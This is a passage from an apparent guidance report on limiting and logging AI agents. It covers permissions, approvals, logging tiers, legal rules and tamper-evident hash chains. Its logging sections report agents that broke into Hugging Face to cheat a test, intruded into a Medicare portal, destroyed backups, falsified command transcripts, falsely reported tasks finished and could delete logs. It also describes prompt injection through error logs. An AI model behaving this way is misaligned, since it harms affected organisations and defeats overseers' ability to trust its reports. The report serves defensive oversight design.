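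#### Permissions spread across several agents

All of these systems can give each agent modest permissions and still miss what a group of agents can do together. Parisel adds "least autonomy" to least privilege to deal with this. His condition has three parts:

- no agent may have, directly or through agents it can influence, two permissions that lie too far apart in the organisation's structure
- somebody must have explicitly authorised each significant link through which one agent can influence another
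- no pair of agents may form a forbidden combination, for example by linking two areas that the organisation wants to keep separate.

In one of his examples, an agent seeks the release of restricted material and writes the evidence for it, and a second agent reads that evidence and decides. Neither agent has an unreasonable permission, so both would probably pass if reviewed separately. But the first agent can influence the decision that gives it access, so the approval is not independent.

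Parisel presents a formal model with a worked example, but doesn't measure whether organisations that follow it have fewer incidents or complete fewer tasks. A company with a few agents could get much of the benefit by drawing the links on paper and looking for an agent that can influence its own approver.

### Human approval as a limit

Requiring approval limits an agent only if the system that carries out the action enforces the requirement. Instructing the agent to ask first is not enough. Each approval should also cover only one exact action, so that the agent can't get a harmless draft approved and then send a different text.

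The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that designers or operators, never the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They recommend requiring approval where an error would have serious consequences, and give system resets, outgoing network connections and the deletion of critical records as examples. Requests to delete logs should be quarantined until a person reviews them. OpenAI asks for an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers.

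For the example agents, this means approving each reply before the support agent sends it and each deletion before the operations agent makes it. The documentation assistant needs no approvals. Neither does the summariser, because approval after it has read a record comes too late to protect the record.

People get used to approving permission prompts. Parkinson and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of them. This is consistent with habit but doesn't prove it, because most of the requests may have deserved approval. If users saw 1,000 prompts and 10 were harmful, they would have refused 70, which could include every harmful one or none. A better measure is how often people approve requests they should refuse, which a company can test by occasionally inserting a harmless request that is plainly outside the task.

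The Frontier Model Forum warns that approvals may create only an illusion of oversight if people click through them without checking. Such approvals can be worse than none if the company relies on them to justify giving an agent wider access.

Asking people for approval less often should help them notice suspicious requests. Progent lets an agent's routine calls go ahead without a prompt and shows a person only proposals to widen its permissions. In the simulation by Parkinson and colleagues, a manipulated agent's requests for access to 22 more private repositories reach the owner as one question, during a task meant to summarise public issues. The owner is much more likely to notice something wrong than with 22 separate prompts. This is still only a plausible design, and Parkinson and colleagues propose user studies to test it.

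OpenAI says that an approval prompt should show the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination. Priya would learn very little from "Allow the support agent to use email?", but she would have a reason to stop if the prompt read "Send this reply, which contains a home address, to an email address not on the customer's record?" Parkinson and colleagues add that the system that issues permissions should supply these facts, because a manipulated agent may describe its request misleadingly.

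Some approvals can go to other agents. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners suggest requiring several agents to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and a person to approve as well when the stakes are high. Agents don't get tired of approval requests, but copies of the same model may all accept the same bad argument.

### What tight limits cost

These limits can make an agent less useful, because small error rates add up over a long task. If a task takes 20 tool calls and the system wrongly refuses 1 per cent of legitimate calls, about 18 per cent of tasks will have at least one wrongful refusal, assuming refusals are independent. At 5 per cent, the figure is about 64 per cent of tasks, and employees who have to step in that often will soon do the work themselves.

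Staff may also turn to another tool. If the approved support agent can't open an attachment, a hurried employee may paste the customer's complaint into a chatbot on a personal account, where the company has neither limits nor logs. OpenAI's warning about less governed alternatives applies here, and a limit that seems safe can increase the total risk. In a milder example from the Frontier Model Forum, granting permissions only when a task needs them and revoking them straight afterwards is inconvenient for recurring work, such as updating a calendar from an inbox every day.

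However, much access goes unused, so removing it should cause little disruption. Parkinson and colleagues cite a 2023 Microsoft report in which identities across several cloud services used only 1 per cent of their permissions. They also cite a study that found 99.8 per cent of 447,000 automated workflows on GitHub had more privileges than they needed. Neither figure is about AI agents, and some unused permissions are there for emergencies. But they suggest that most organisations could tighten access considerably with little noticeable effect.

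A company can test a new limit by running it for a few weeks without enforcing it and recording which calls it would have refused. If most of those calls were legitimate, the limit needs revising. This test is safe only for actions the company was already willing to allow. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging any such mechanism by its wrongful refusals, its burden on users and its delays, as well as by the attacks it prevents. Researchers have not yet agreed on how to do this, so the systems described above are hard to compare.

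Refusals do less damage when they come with an explanation. Progent tells the agent why it blocked a call, so the agent can try a permitted route. OpenAI wants operators to know which limit stopped a task and what evidence would justify an exception. If the task needs more access, the agent should pause while someone decides, and any extra access should expire. Far fewer users will give up on the system if an exception takes five minutes to obtain rather than a week.

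Some tasks may still require an agent to have unrestricted access to the payroll, the bank account and the open internet to be useful. In that case, the company can split the work between agents or keep a person involved in the process. It may also not need an agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise considering other solutions for repetitive work. For example, ordinary software can pay matched invoices without being able to renew a contract.

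## Deciding how much of an agent's activity to log

Even tight access limits leave an agent able to do some harm, and an organisation needs logs to find out what happened. Logs should be more complete for agents with more autonomy. If the documentation assistant suggests a clumsy sentence, the technical writer sees it immediately and can ignore it, so a detailed log adds little. But if the operations agent breaks a server at three in the morning, nobody is there to see it, and the engineers who investigate have only the log and the agent's own account, which may be wrong.

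Logs should also be more complete where an unexplained action would do more harm. Suppose a hospital discovers that an injected instruction misdirected its medical-record summariser for a day. If the log lists the 40 records the agent opened, the hospital can warn those patients. Without the list, the hospital has to assume that the agent exposed every record it could reach. Similarly, an engineer can't restore a server setting if nobody saved its previous value.

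But sensitive data is also a reason to log less, because a log that copies patient records gives them another place to leak from. The hospital can log which records the summariser opened without copying their contents. A single scale for how much to log can't capture the difference between recording access and copying contents.

### Who recommends proportionate logging

Most guidance implies that logging should increase with autonomy and sensitivity but doesn't quite state it. OpenAI advises stronger controls as an agent's potential impact increases, but it lists the same minimum data to collect for every agent. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that greater autonomy amplifies the effects of incomplete oversight. They want safeguards to suit the risk of each action but ask for comprehensive logs without distinguishing between agents.

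OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes security standards, comes closer. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) quotes two requirements from OWASP's AI Security Verification Standard. One is to log all AI interactions with their session context, and the other is to record the approver, time, parameters and outcome of "security-critical proactive actions". In effect, the standard has two levels of logging, with more detail for actions that could do more harm. Article 12(2) of the EU's AI Act also contains a version of the rule. It calls for a level of traceability appropriate to a high-risk system's intended purpose, but doesn't specify the level for each purpose.

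*AgentRiskBOM* (2026) gives the most specific version. It proposes a format for listing an agent's components and risks. Software reads the list and applies fixed rules to recommend controls. Under these rules, an agent that combines high autonomy with tools in the top two tiers needs tamper-resistant logging, along with least privilege, human approval and an emergency stop. An agent with persistent memory of sensitive data needs a log of what it retrieves, as well as redaction and limits on how long the organisation keeps the data. An agent that meets both conditions needs both kinds of logging.

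*AgentRiskBOM* also scores how well existing agents support an audit. Coding agents did best, with a mean of 34.6 out of 100, and agents that answer questions from retrieved documents did worst, with 21.0. The scores depend on the paper's own criteria, but the ranking is worrying because document-reading agents, such as the summariser, often have access to confidential files.

No government, standards body or AI developer appears to have published a numerical version of the rule. An organisation that wants one has to choose its own numbers and be ready to justify them.

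### Combining the three ratings

The obvious approach is to combine an agent's ratings for autonomy, data and actions into one score and log more as the score rises. The table shows two ways of doing this, using the illustrative ratings given earlier.

| Agent | Autonomy, data, actions | Multiplied (out of 64) | Highest (out of 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Support agent | 2, 3, 3 | 18 | 3 |
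| Medical-record summariser | 1, 4, 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Operations agent | 4, 3, 4 | 48 | 4 |

Multiplying the ratings puts the summariser, which reads patient records, close to the documentation assistant, which reads published manuals. Multiplication suits risks in which every factor is necessary for harm. For example, an insurer can multiply the chance of a fire by its cost, because a fire that never happens costs nothing. But a leak of patient records can be severe even if the agent has little autonomy and can't change anything. The ratings are also only ranks, so a 4 doesn't mean twice as much harm as a 2, and the product of three ranks has no clear meaning.

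Taking the highest rating corrects the summariser's position but gives it the same score as the operations agent. If a score of 4 means keeping everything, the hospital would fill its logs with copies of patient records. It would also pay to save the state of systems before and after each action, even though the summariser can't change those systems.

Adding the ratings gives 3, 8, 6 and 11, which is a more sensible order. However, an agent rated 2, 2, 2 scores 6, the same as the summariser, and needs a quite different log. Any single score has this problem because it shows how worried to be about an agent but not what to record.

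### A separate job for each rating

The scheme below is an illustration that no source prescribes. Autonomy determines how complete the trace is and how soon someone reviews it. Data sensitivity determines what content the organisation keeps and who may see it. Action sensitivity determines whether the organisation saves the state before and after a change. Every agent also keeps the minimum record, which is a few facts about each action, such as who asked for it, which tool the agent called and what happened.

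| Score | Autonomy: trace and review | Data: content and access | Actions: saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Minimum record; review after a complaint | Content optional; agent's team | None |
| 2 | Also each approval and what the approver saw; weekly review of a sample | Prompts and output; agent's team and security staff | The new value |
| 3 | Also every step of the task; daily review | Masked prompts and output, with references to the data read; owner and security staff | The item before and after |
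| 4 | Every step, with immediate alerts; review by the next morning | References in the main log; output in a sealed store that two people must open together | As for 3, with the earlier state on a separate system before the change goes ahead |

"Every step" includes the model's calls, any requests a system refused and messages to other agents. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agent logs, distinguishes between recording individual calls, linking the steps of one run and recording exchanges between agents. A record of isolated tool calls shows what an agent did but may not show why. For an unattended agent, the trace should also include any written reasoning the model's provider makes available. Wijk and colleagues needed such material to work out why OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face.

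Masking replaces details such as names and card numbers before the log stores the text. A reference identifies the record the agent read without copying it, but this works only if the source system can still show what the record contained at the time. If a customer has since moved house, an investigator who opens the record will see the new address, so the reference should include a version number. If the database doesn't keep old versions, the organisation has to copy the important fields into the log or accept that it may not be able to reconstruct exactly what the agent saw.

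The saved copy of the earlier state belongs on a separate system because an agent that can reach the copy may destroy it along with the original, as happened with PocketOS's backups.

Applied to the four agents, the scheme gives the following results.

| Agent | Trace and review | Content and access | Saved state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documentation assistant (1, 1, 1) | Minimum record; review after a complaint | Optional; writing team | None |
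| Support agent (2, 3, 3) | Minimum record and approvals; weekly sample | Masked prompts and drafts, with references to customer records; service manager and security staff | Ticket before and after; agent's draft and the reply as sent |
| Medical-record summariser (1, 4, 1) | Minimum record; daily automated check of the records it opened | References to patient records; summaries in a sealed store | None |
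| Operations agent (4, 3, 4) | Every step; immediate alerts; review the next morning | Masked prompts, output and fault tickets; head of infrastructure and security staff | Settings and data before and after, with the earlier copy on a separate system |

The summariser and the operations agent have very different logs. The support agent's saved state is also useful in an ordinary dispute. If a reply promises a refund the company doesn't offer, comparing the agent's draft with the sent reply shows whether the agent or a staff member added the promise.

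The daily check on the summariser is an exception to the scheme, which would otherwise leave the agent's log unread until somebody complained. An autonomy score of 1 is based on the assumption that a person can see what the agent is doing. The clinician sees the finished summary, but not whether the agent opened 50 other patients' records while writing it. Software can compare the records opened with the clinician's list of patients, without showing anyone what the records contain.

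The scheme also depends on correct ratings, and a short list of permissions can mislead a rater, as it might have with OpenAI's test agents. The minimum record guards against such errors because it shows every action of an agent that nobody thought needed watching.

### How much space the logs need

In an example with invented figures, a company's agents make 80,000 tool calls a day. The minimum record takes 2 KB per call, and a fuller log that includes the content record (prompts, model output and the data read or written) takes 60 KB per call.

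| Log | Per call | Per day | Over 180 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum record | 2 KB | 160 MB | 29 GB |
| With the content record | 60 KB | 4.8 GB | 864 GB |

Either log would fit on one ordinary disk. Protecting the log, making it searchable and getting someone to read it would take more work than storing it. At 30 seconds a call, reading one day's log would take about 667 hours.

An organisation also has to decide which parts of the log its search system should cover. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) turns the AI Act's requirements into questions for organisations, including whether to log only metadata or the full content, and which of these any analysis tools should use. Metadata here means facts about a call, such as its time and the tool used, but not its text. A company could make the minimum record searchable and open the content only when a search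 finds something odd.

Much of the larger log may be repetition. At each step, a harness typically sends the model the whole conversation so far, including earlier tool results. Suppose a task takes 20 tool calls and each adds 6 KB of new text. Saving the model's entire input each time takes

6 × (1 + 2 + … + 20) = 6 × 210 = 1,260 KB

or 63 KB per call. Saving each piece of text once and referring back to it takes only 120 KB for the task, or 6 KB per call. At 80,000 calls a day, that would reduce the 180-day total from roughly 900 GB to about 86 GB without losing any information. The order of the pieces has to be part of the record so that an investigator can rebuild the model's exact input.

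Keeping full content for only some agents has a similar effect. If the operations agent makes 5,000 of the calls and each is logged in full at 60 KB, while the other 75,000 calls get the minimum record, the logs total 450 MB a day, or 81 GB over 180 days.

### Sampling

A company can also keep the content record for only a random sample of its agents' work, which is good for measuring common problems. For example, if 5 per cent of 80,000 calls involve some minor error, a 1 per cent sample of 800 calls will usually give an estimate between about 3.5 and 6.5 per cent.

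Random sampling is bad at catching rare events, which are often the ones that matter most. A 1 per cent sample has only a 1 in 100 chance of including a particular call, such as one that deletes a database. If an agent makes ten harmful calls in a month, the chance of recording the content of at least one is

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6 per cent

To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the company would have to keep about 26 per cent of all calls. Even then, it would on average lack the content of seven of the ten.

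The sample should consist of whole tasks, not separate calls. If a company kept a random half of all calls, the chance of having every step of a 20-call task would be about one in a million. Something other than the agent should choose the tasks, and the agent shouldn't be able to tell which were chosen, in case it behaves differently on them.

A better way to catch rare events is to save the content of every task for a short time, then delete it unless there is a reason to keep it, such as a refused call, a rejected approval request, an unusual number of reads or a customer complaint. Keeping a small random sample is still useful, because some problems won't cause any of these.

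The waiting period must be long enough for people to notice a problem. OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to document its agent's intrusion into the Medicare portal. About as long passed between the first sighting of its agents' message board and the discovery that they had broken into Hugging Face. A company that deleted untriggered content after three days would probably have lost the record of the Medicare session.

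The minimum record should not be sampled. It is small enough to keep for every call, and without it an investigator can't tell how many other calls resemble a harmful one.

### The case for logging everything

Some designs avoid these choices by logging everything. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (2026) describes a system that records every prompt, retrieval, tool call, model call, human decision and denial of access. Risk affects only who must approve an action. The agent can do reversible lookups alone, an analyst countersigns medium-impact actions, and a named person must approve severe or hard-to-reverse ones.

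The main argument for this approach is that nobody knows in advance what an investigator will need. Selective logs can also be ambiguous. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that ordinary logs contain only what the code producing them happens to record, with no guarantee of completeness. A missing entry could therefore mean that the agent did nothing, or that no programmer thought to log what it did. The paper calls for audit records that are "complete by construction". If the system can't carry out an action without recording it, a gap in the record suggests a fault or tampering.

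The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want logging to be on by default and monitoring to cover agents' internal reasoning as well as their inputs and outputs. But they warn that long reasoning chains and extensive context produce very large logs, and that much of this material can be repetitive, loosely structured or unnecessary for oversight. Large logs make it harder to find the few entries that matter. The directorate and its partners recommend storage-efficient logging that keeps critical information, but they don't specify a method. One obvious option is to save repeated text only once.

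The US government's experience is also evidence against logging everything. In 2021, after the SolarWinds breach, the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued memorandum M-21-31, which told federal agencies to keep many types of log for long periods. OMB replaced it in May 2026, criticising it for requiring agencies to retain "vast quantities of logging data without clear utility", according to MeriTalk's *White House Revamps Federal Cyber Logging Rules*. FedScoop's *OMB swaps Biden-era cyber memo for new prioritized logging tactic* reports that by August 2023 more than a dozen agencies had failed to meet even the old memo's most basic requirements.

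CyberScoop's *White House charts new course for federal agencies and cybersecurity logging* reports that at least one analyst feared the change could do harm. In October 2025, Bill Wright of the software company Elastic had argued in FedScoop for the opposite reform, saying that agencies should continuously collect all types of log in one place to create an unbroken chain of evidence. Elastic sells software for storing and searching logs, so it stood to gain from that rule, but his point about gaps in the evidence is still sound. The agencies' failure to comply shows that the old requirements were difficult, but it doesn't show that the logs would have been useless. The memos also concern whole government networks, which produce far more data than one company's agents.

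An organisation can resolve much of the disagreement by logging every action but being selective about content. OpenAI takes roughly this position when it argues that useful evidence "does not require indiscriminate collection of content". It recommends keeping the references and decision details that reviewers need. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026) similarly lists a wide range of events to log, including permission checks, use of credentials, memory updates and network requests. But it recommends selective logging and controlled access because logs may contain users' sensitive data.

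With this compromise, an investigator may someday need text that nobody kept. That risk is serious enough to justify keeping nearly everything from the operations agent. For the summariser, though, a second copy of every patient's history would probably do more harm than an occasional gap in the log.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

The AI Act sets minimum logging duties for high-risk AI systems, a category that includes some uses in recruitment, medicine and critical infrastructure. *Agentic process evidence* notes that each organisation has to determine whether its own use is high-risk, and whether it is acting as a provider or a deployer. A provider develops a system or has it developed and puts it on the market under its own name, while a deployer uses it in its work. Three articles concern logs:

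- **Article 12** requires a high-risk system to be technically capable of recording events automatically throughout its lifetime. The events must help people identify risks, monitor the system after its release and oversee its operation.
- **Article 19** requires providers to keep the automatically generated logs under their control for a period suited to the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise.
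- **Article 26** gives deployers the same six-month minimum for logs under their control, and also requires them to monitor how the system operates.

These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amending law, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Sharif's *Agent Audit Trail*, a draft proposal for a standard log format, gives 2 August 2026 as the date of the Act's full application, which does not reflect the postponement.

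The summariser could fall under the later date if regulators treat it as part of a medical device. The operations agent might fall under the earlier date if it serves as a safety component of critical infrastructure. The documentation assistant and the support agent are unlikely to be high-risk in the roles described here.

*Agentic process evidence* points out that neither the Act nor ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI, specifies what a log of an agent's session should look like. Sharif also complains that no standard exists for how agents should record their activities, and that suppliers' formats vary too much for auditors to compare them.

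The six-month minimum may therefore apply even to content that an organisation keeps for a shorter time than the minimum record. Article 19 covers logs that the system generates automatically, and the organisation may struggle to argue that automatically saved prompts are not such logs. But data protection law may require it to delete personal data sooner, and the Act allows for such exceptions. The safest course is to decide before deployment which material forms the legally required log, and to write down the reasons. Article 14 separately requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use, and keeping a log doesn't satisfy that requirement.

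Many deployers will depend on a supplier for part of the record. If the summariser runs on another company's model, the hospital may control the log of access to patient records but not the log of model calls. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* includes the question of whether logs show each external component's version and role in the output. A deployer can specify the necessary logs and their retention periods in the contract, since it may have no way to get the logs after an incident.

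### The US federal logging rules

The logging tiers in M-21-31 are no longer in force, though articles and product guides still refer to them. The memo rated agencies from EL0 to EL3 by how many of the required types of log they collected, starting with the most critical. Agencies had one year to reach EL1, 18 months to reach EL2 and two years to reach EL3, according to Elastic's *From M-21-31 to M-26-14*. The tiers measured an agency's overall logging, so they were never a scale for deciding how much to log about a particular system.

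Memorandum M-26-14, OMB's *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility* (2026), replaced the old memo, rescinding it with immediate effect. Agencies must now prioritize logs that help them monitor their networks in real time, hunt for threats and investigate incidents. Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) describes this as a more risk-based approach.

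| | M-21-31 (2021) | M-26-14 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Rescinded in May 2026 | In force |
| Levels | EL0 to EL3 | Five, from "Ineffective" to "Optimal" |
| What to log | A long list of log types | Whatever the two priorities require |
| Retention | 30 months | Six months searchable; one year retrievable |

Splunk, which sells log-management software, says the new memo lets agencies drop low-value sources if they can show they still meet both priorities. FedScoop's *Logging has entered the AI era* stresses the requirement that logs be searchable, because stored logs are little use in a fast-moving investigation if analysts can't query them.

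CISA had to turn these priorities into more detailed guidance, and *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reported its release on 24 August. Agencies had until late November, 90 days from publication, to submit their plans. MeriTalk reports that they then have 120 days to reach a basic standard, 180 to reach an intermediate one and 320 to reach an advanced one. It is therefore too early to know whether the risk-based approach works better than the old one.

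### Choosing a retention period

M-26-14 doesn't bind private companies, but its retention periods are a reasonable starting point. Keeping the minimum record for a year, with at least the latest six months searchable, would also exceed the AI Act's six-month minimum. At 160 MB a day, a year of the minimum record comes to about 58 GB. Retention of exactly 180 days would fall slightly short of the EU minimum, because six calendar months last 181 to 184 days.

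The company can keep the content record for less time where the law allows. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, recommends keeping logs needed for compliance for years and deleting short-term debugging logs early. For the support and operations agents, 90 days would be plausible, since that is about a month longer than the eight weeks OpenAI took to recognise its agents' intrusions. If an investigation begins, the company should suspend deletion for the affected tasks, including tasks by other agents that read the suspect agent's output.

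## What each log entry should contain and how to protect it

A year of logs is little help if the entries don't show who asked for an action or what it changed. OpenAI lists six kinds of information to collect at a minimum, and these make up the minimum record:

- who started the work, which agent did it and for what task
- the relevant context and policy, with as little sensitive content as possible
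- the tool action and its destination
- any required approvals, and the decisions of the systems that enforce limits
- the result of the action and its material effect
- links to the organisation's other security records.

An older benchmark is AU-3, a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalogue of security and privacy controls. Tarleton State University's *AU-3* lists six things that records must establish: what type of event occurred, when it occurred, where it occurred, its source, its outcome, and the identity of the people or things involved. Open Security Architecture's *AU-03 Content of Audit Records* lists the control for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems.

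AU-3 explicitly requires the time, which OpenAI's list doesn't mention. But AU-3 doesn't mention the task or the policy that allowed an action. It also requires identities but not roles, so an entry could name both Priya and the support agent without showing which one made the request and which one acted.

OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, gives software a common vocabulary for reporting what it does. Its *Gen AI* lists the fields for AI systems. These cover models and tools in detail, but there are no fields for the person who started the work, approvals or policy decisions. A company has to add those fields itself or borrow them from another vocabulary.

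| OpenAI's minimum | AU-3 | OpenTelemetry's AI fields |
|---|---|---|
| Person who started the work | Identity, but not role | None |
| Agent | Identity, but not role | ID, name and version |
| Task | None | Conversation ID and workflow name, which only approximate it |
| Context and policy | None | Prompts and retrieved documents; no policy |
| Tool action and destination | Type of event and where it occurred | Tool name, arguments and call ID |
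| Approvals and enforcement decisions | None | None |
| Result and effect | Outcome | Tool result |

Many OpenTelemetry fields are optional. For every agent run, OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* requires only the type of operation and the AI provider. It requires the agent's ID only "if applicable" and leaves prompts off by default. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* also leaves the list of retrieved documents off by default. A hospital should turn that list on for its medical-record summariser. Each item needs only an identifier and a relevance score, so the list can show which records the agent retrieved without copying them.

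These conventions are still changing. OpenTelemetry has moved them to a separate repository, and TrueFoundry, a software vendor, reported that in August 2026 the repository was still marked "Development" and had no official release. Existing software is supposed to keep using its old version of the conventions unless someone switches it, so two agents in one company may use different names for the same fact. The log should therefore record which version of the conventions each agent uses.

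### An example entry

At 02:14, the operations agent raises the limit on a payment server's connections to its database. At 02:40, customers' payments start to fail because the database can't handle that many connections. The table shows the agent's log entry for the change, with invented values. For each field, it also gives a question that an investigator couldn't answer from the entry without that field.

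| Field | Entry | Question without an answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 48,212, at 02:14:07 on 12 November | Did the change come before the failures? |
| Initiator | Night repair schedule, set up by the head of infrastructure | Who asked for this work? |
| Agent | Operations agent, release 3.2, copy 2, with its model version | Which other copies might do the same? |
| Task | Grant T-907, to repair fault F-2291 | Was the change part of the job? |
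| Context | Fault ticket F-2291, version 3 | What had the agent read? |
| Policy | Server-change rules, version 12 | Which rules applied that night? |
| Tool action | Raise connection limit from 200 to 500 | What did the agent try to do, and what was the old value? |
| Destination | Payment server 14 | Which server needs repair? |
| Approval | None required for limits up to 500 | Did the agent skip a required approval? |
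| Enforcement decision | Allowed; fourth of ten servers permitted tonight | Did anything check the request? |
| Result | Server accepted the request | Did the server refuse? |
| Effect | Limit read back as 500 at 02:14:09 | Did the setting really change? |
| Links | Entry 48,211; cloud provider's request number; copy of old settings | Do other systems' records agree? |

This entry suggests that the agent did only what it was allowed to do. The fault was in the rule, which let the agent set a limit higher than the database could support, so the engineers should correct the rule. The entry will then need the rule's version number, because without it someone could later compare the entry with the corrected rule and wrongly conclude that the agent had broken it.

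The entry records the result and the effect in separate fields because a server can accept a request and then fail to carry it out. OpenAI wants responders to be able to tell an unsafe attempt that a control blocked from an unauthorised effect that actually occurred. Some effects, like the payment failures, appear only after the entry is written, and an investigator can find them only by following the links to other systems' records.

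Entries for the documentation assistant would be much shorter, but they should still have "none required" in the approval field, because a blank could also mean that the logging software failed.

### Following a chain through a sub-agent

Entry 48,212 names the operations agent, but a sub-agent first suggested raising the limit. Each entry below identifies the step before it.

| Entry | Actor | Previous step | Action |
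|---|---|---|---|
| 48,209 | Operations agent | Grant T-907 | Started a diagnosis sub-agent that could read server 14's error log until 02:30 |
| 48,210 | Diagnosis sub-agent | 48,209 | Read the error log |
| 48,211 | Diagnosis sub-agent | 48,210 | Advised the operations agent to raise the limit to 500 |
| 48,212 | Operations agent | 48,211 | Raised the limit |

Without these links, an investigator might spend a day examining the operations agent's instructions. The error log is a better place to start, because error messages often repeat what customers typed, which could have included a prompt injection. The links show only what each agent received before it acted, so the investigator still has to work out whether the advice caused the change.

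The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners describe a similar problem in which planning, retrieval and execution agents together approve a wrong payment. Each agent makes part of the decision, and the fragmented logs make the error hard to find. The agencies recommend a unified audit log of everything that passes between agents. If the sub-agent belongs to another supplier, the request has to include the task identifier so that both companies' log entries can be matched.

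### What the gateway, the machine and the harness record

No single system records everything an agent does. OpenAI distinguishes between records from the harness, from the machine the agent runs on, and from the access gateway, which checks requests before they reach a protected service. If the operations agent changes the connection limit by running a script, each of these sources may record only part of what happened.

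| Source | What it records | What it may miss |
|---|---|---|
| Access gateway | The request to the cloud provider, the authority behind it and whether the gateway allowed it | Anything that doesn't pass through the gateway, such as deleting a local file |
| Machine | The script starting, the files it edited and the connections it opened | The task and who asked for it |
| Harness | The fault ticket, the model's output, the command to run the script and its stated purpose | What the script did once it was running |

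An investigator with only the harness's record would know that the agent ran a script called "fix limits", but not whether the script also copied a password file. The machine's record could show the copying, but not what the agent was trying to do. The affected system's log is a useful fourth source because it shows what arrived there, whichever route the request took. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that tools may operate outside an agent system's monitoring boundary, so a company has to arrange these logs separately.

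The agent's own account can't replace these records. In a two-week test by Natalie Shapira and colleagues, cited in *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026), autonomous agents reported finishing tasks while the state of the system contradicted them. Even a transcript of an agent's commands may be false, as some were in the Hugging Face break-in. A record that the machine makes independently can reveal the falsification, so the agencies recommend several independent monitoring systems that check agents' reports against system logs.

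### Recorded reasoning as evidence

Many models write out some reasoning before they act, and some providers let customers keep it. This reasoning can reveal a motive that tool calls don't show. Without it, the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face might have looked like ordinary data theft instead of an attempt to cheat on a test.

But the model also generates the recorded reasoning, and it may leave out something that influenced the action or write what it expects a reader to want. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners warn that an agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down or constrained. An agent that falsifies commands, as some of OpenAI's did, could also write misleading reasoning. Some providers supply only a summary of the reasoning, which may omit other important details.

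An investigator can treat an agent's recorded reasoning like a witness statement and check it against other records. If an agent wrote "the disk is full" before deleting a log, the machine's records will show whether the disk was full. If it wrote that the log would reveal its mistake, the attempt deserves investigation even if the deletion failed. Reasoning that contains nothing suspicious is much weaker evidence, because an agent can do harm without writing down a bad intention.

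Explanations that an agent gives after an incident, such as the PocketOS agent's "confession", deserve even less trust than reasoning recorded before the action. The model may construct them from the conversation so far, while the earlier reasoning was at least written without knowledge of the outcome.

### Keeping agents away from the logs

In the scenario from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, the patching agent could delete firewall logs for a malicious employee because it had write access to them. If the employee had earlier stolen data over the network, those logs might have been the best evidence of the theft.

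The simplest protection is to deny the agent write access to logs, as the agencies recommend. Firewall logs fill disks, but a scheduled program with a fixed retention period can remove old entries without an agent. The log should also record the employee's request and name him as its initiator, so that there is evidence against him of the attempt to destroy evidence.

The firewall should also send each entry to a separate log system as soon as the entry is created, so that a copy survives even if the agent finds a way to delete the local logs. The firewall should be able to add entries there but not change or delete them. The log system also needs its own administrators and credentials, because an attacker who steals a password that works on both systems can erase both copies.

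The operations agent makes this harder because it can change any production server. If that includes the log server, the agent can alter its own record, so its ceiling has to exclude that server. An agent that controls a machine may still be able to stop the software that sends log entries from it, or feed that software false entries. But the agent can't change entries the machine has already sent, and the gateway and cloud provider will still make their own records.

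### Chaining entries with hashes

Someone who controls the log system could still alter an old entry, but a hash chain makes this easier to detect. A hash function turns text of any length into a short value called a hash. With a secure function such as SHA-256, changing one character produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts with the same hash. In a chain, the log system calculates each entry's hash from that entry and the previous entry's hash.

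The following example uses a formula that is easy to check by hand but far too weak for real use:

*h*ₙ = (31 × *h*ₙ₋₁ + *x*ₙ) mod 1,000

Here *x*ₙ is the number in the current entry, *h*ₙ₋₁ is the previous hash, and "mod 1,000" means keeping only the last three digits. The chain starts from *h*₀ = 1.

| Entry | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read connection limit: 200 | 31 × 1 + 200 = 231 | 231 |
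| 2. Set connection limit to 500 | 31 × 231 + 500 = 7,661 | 661 |
| 3. Restarted server 14 | 31 × 661 + 14 = 20,505 | 505 |

Suppose an attacker changes the 500 in entry 2 to 250. An auditor who repeats the calculation gets 7,411, so the hash is 411, which doesn't match the stored 661. If the attacker also replaces 661 with 411, entry 2 looks correct, but the hash of entry 3 should now be 755 (from 31 × 411 + 14 = 12,755) and the log still has 505.

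An attacker who controls the whole chain can replace that hash too. The log then contains 231, 411 and 755, and every calculation works. The auditor can detect the change only by comparing the last hash with a copy of the original, 505, stored where the attacker couldn't reach it. The attacker could also delete entry 3, since the first two entries form a valid chain without it, so the outside copy should include the number of entries as well as the latest hash.

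The more often the company makes these copies, the fewer entries an attacker can rewrite without being detected. If the log system sends its latest hash to an outside service every hour, on the hour, an attacker who takes control at 02:50 has ten minutes to rewrite everything since 02:00, including the change at 02:14. If it sent the hash every minute, the attacker could rewrite at most the last minute of entries.

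A valid chain also doesn't prove that its entries are true. If an agent feeds false information to the log system, the chain preserves it, and an unrecorded action leaves no gap. Comparing the records of the gateway, the machine and the harness is still necessary.

### Secrets and personal data in the logs

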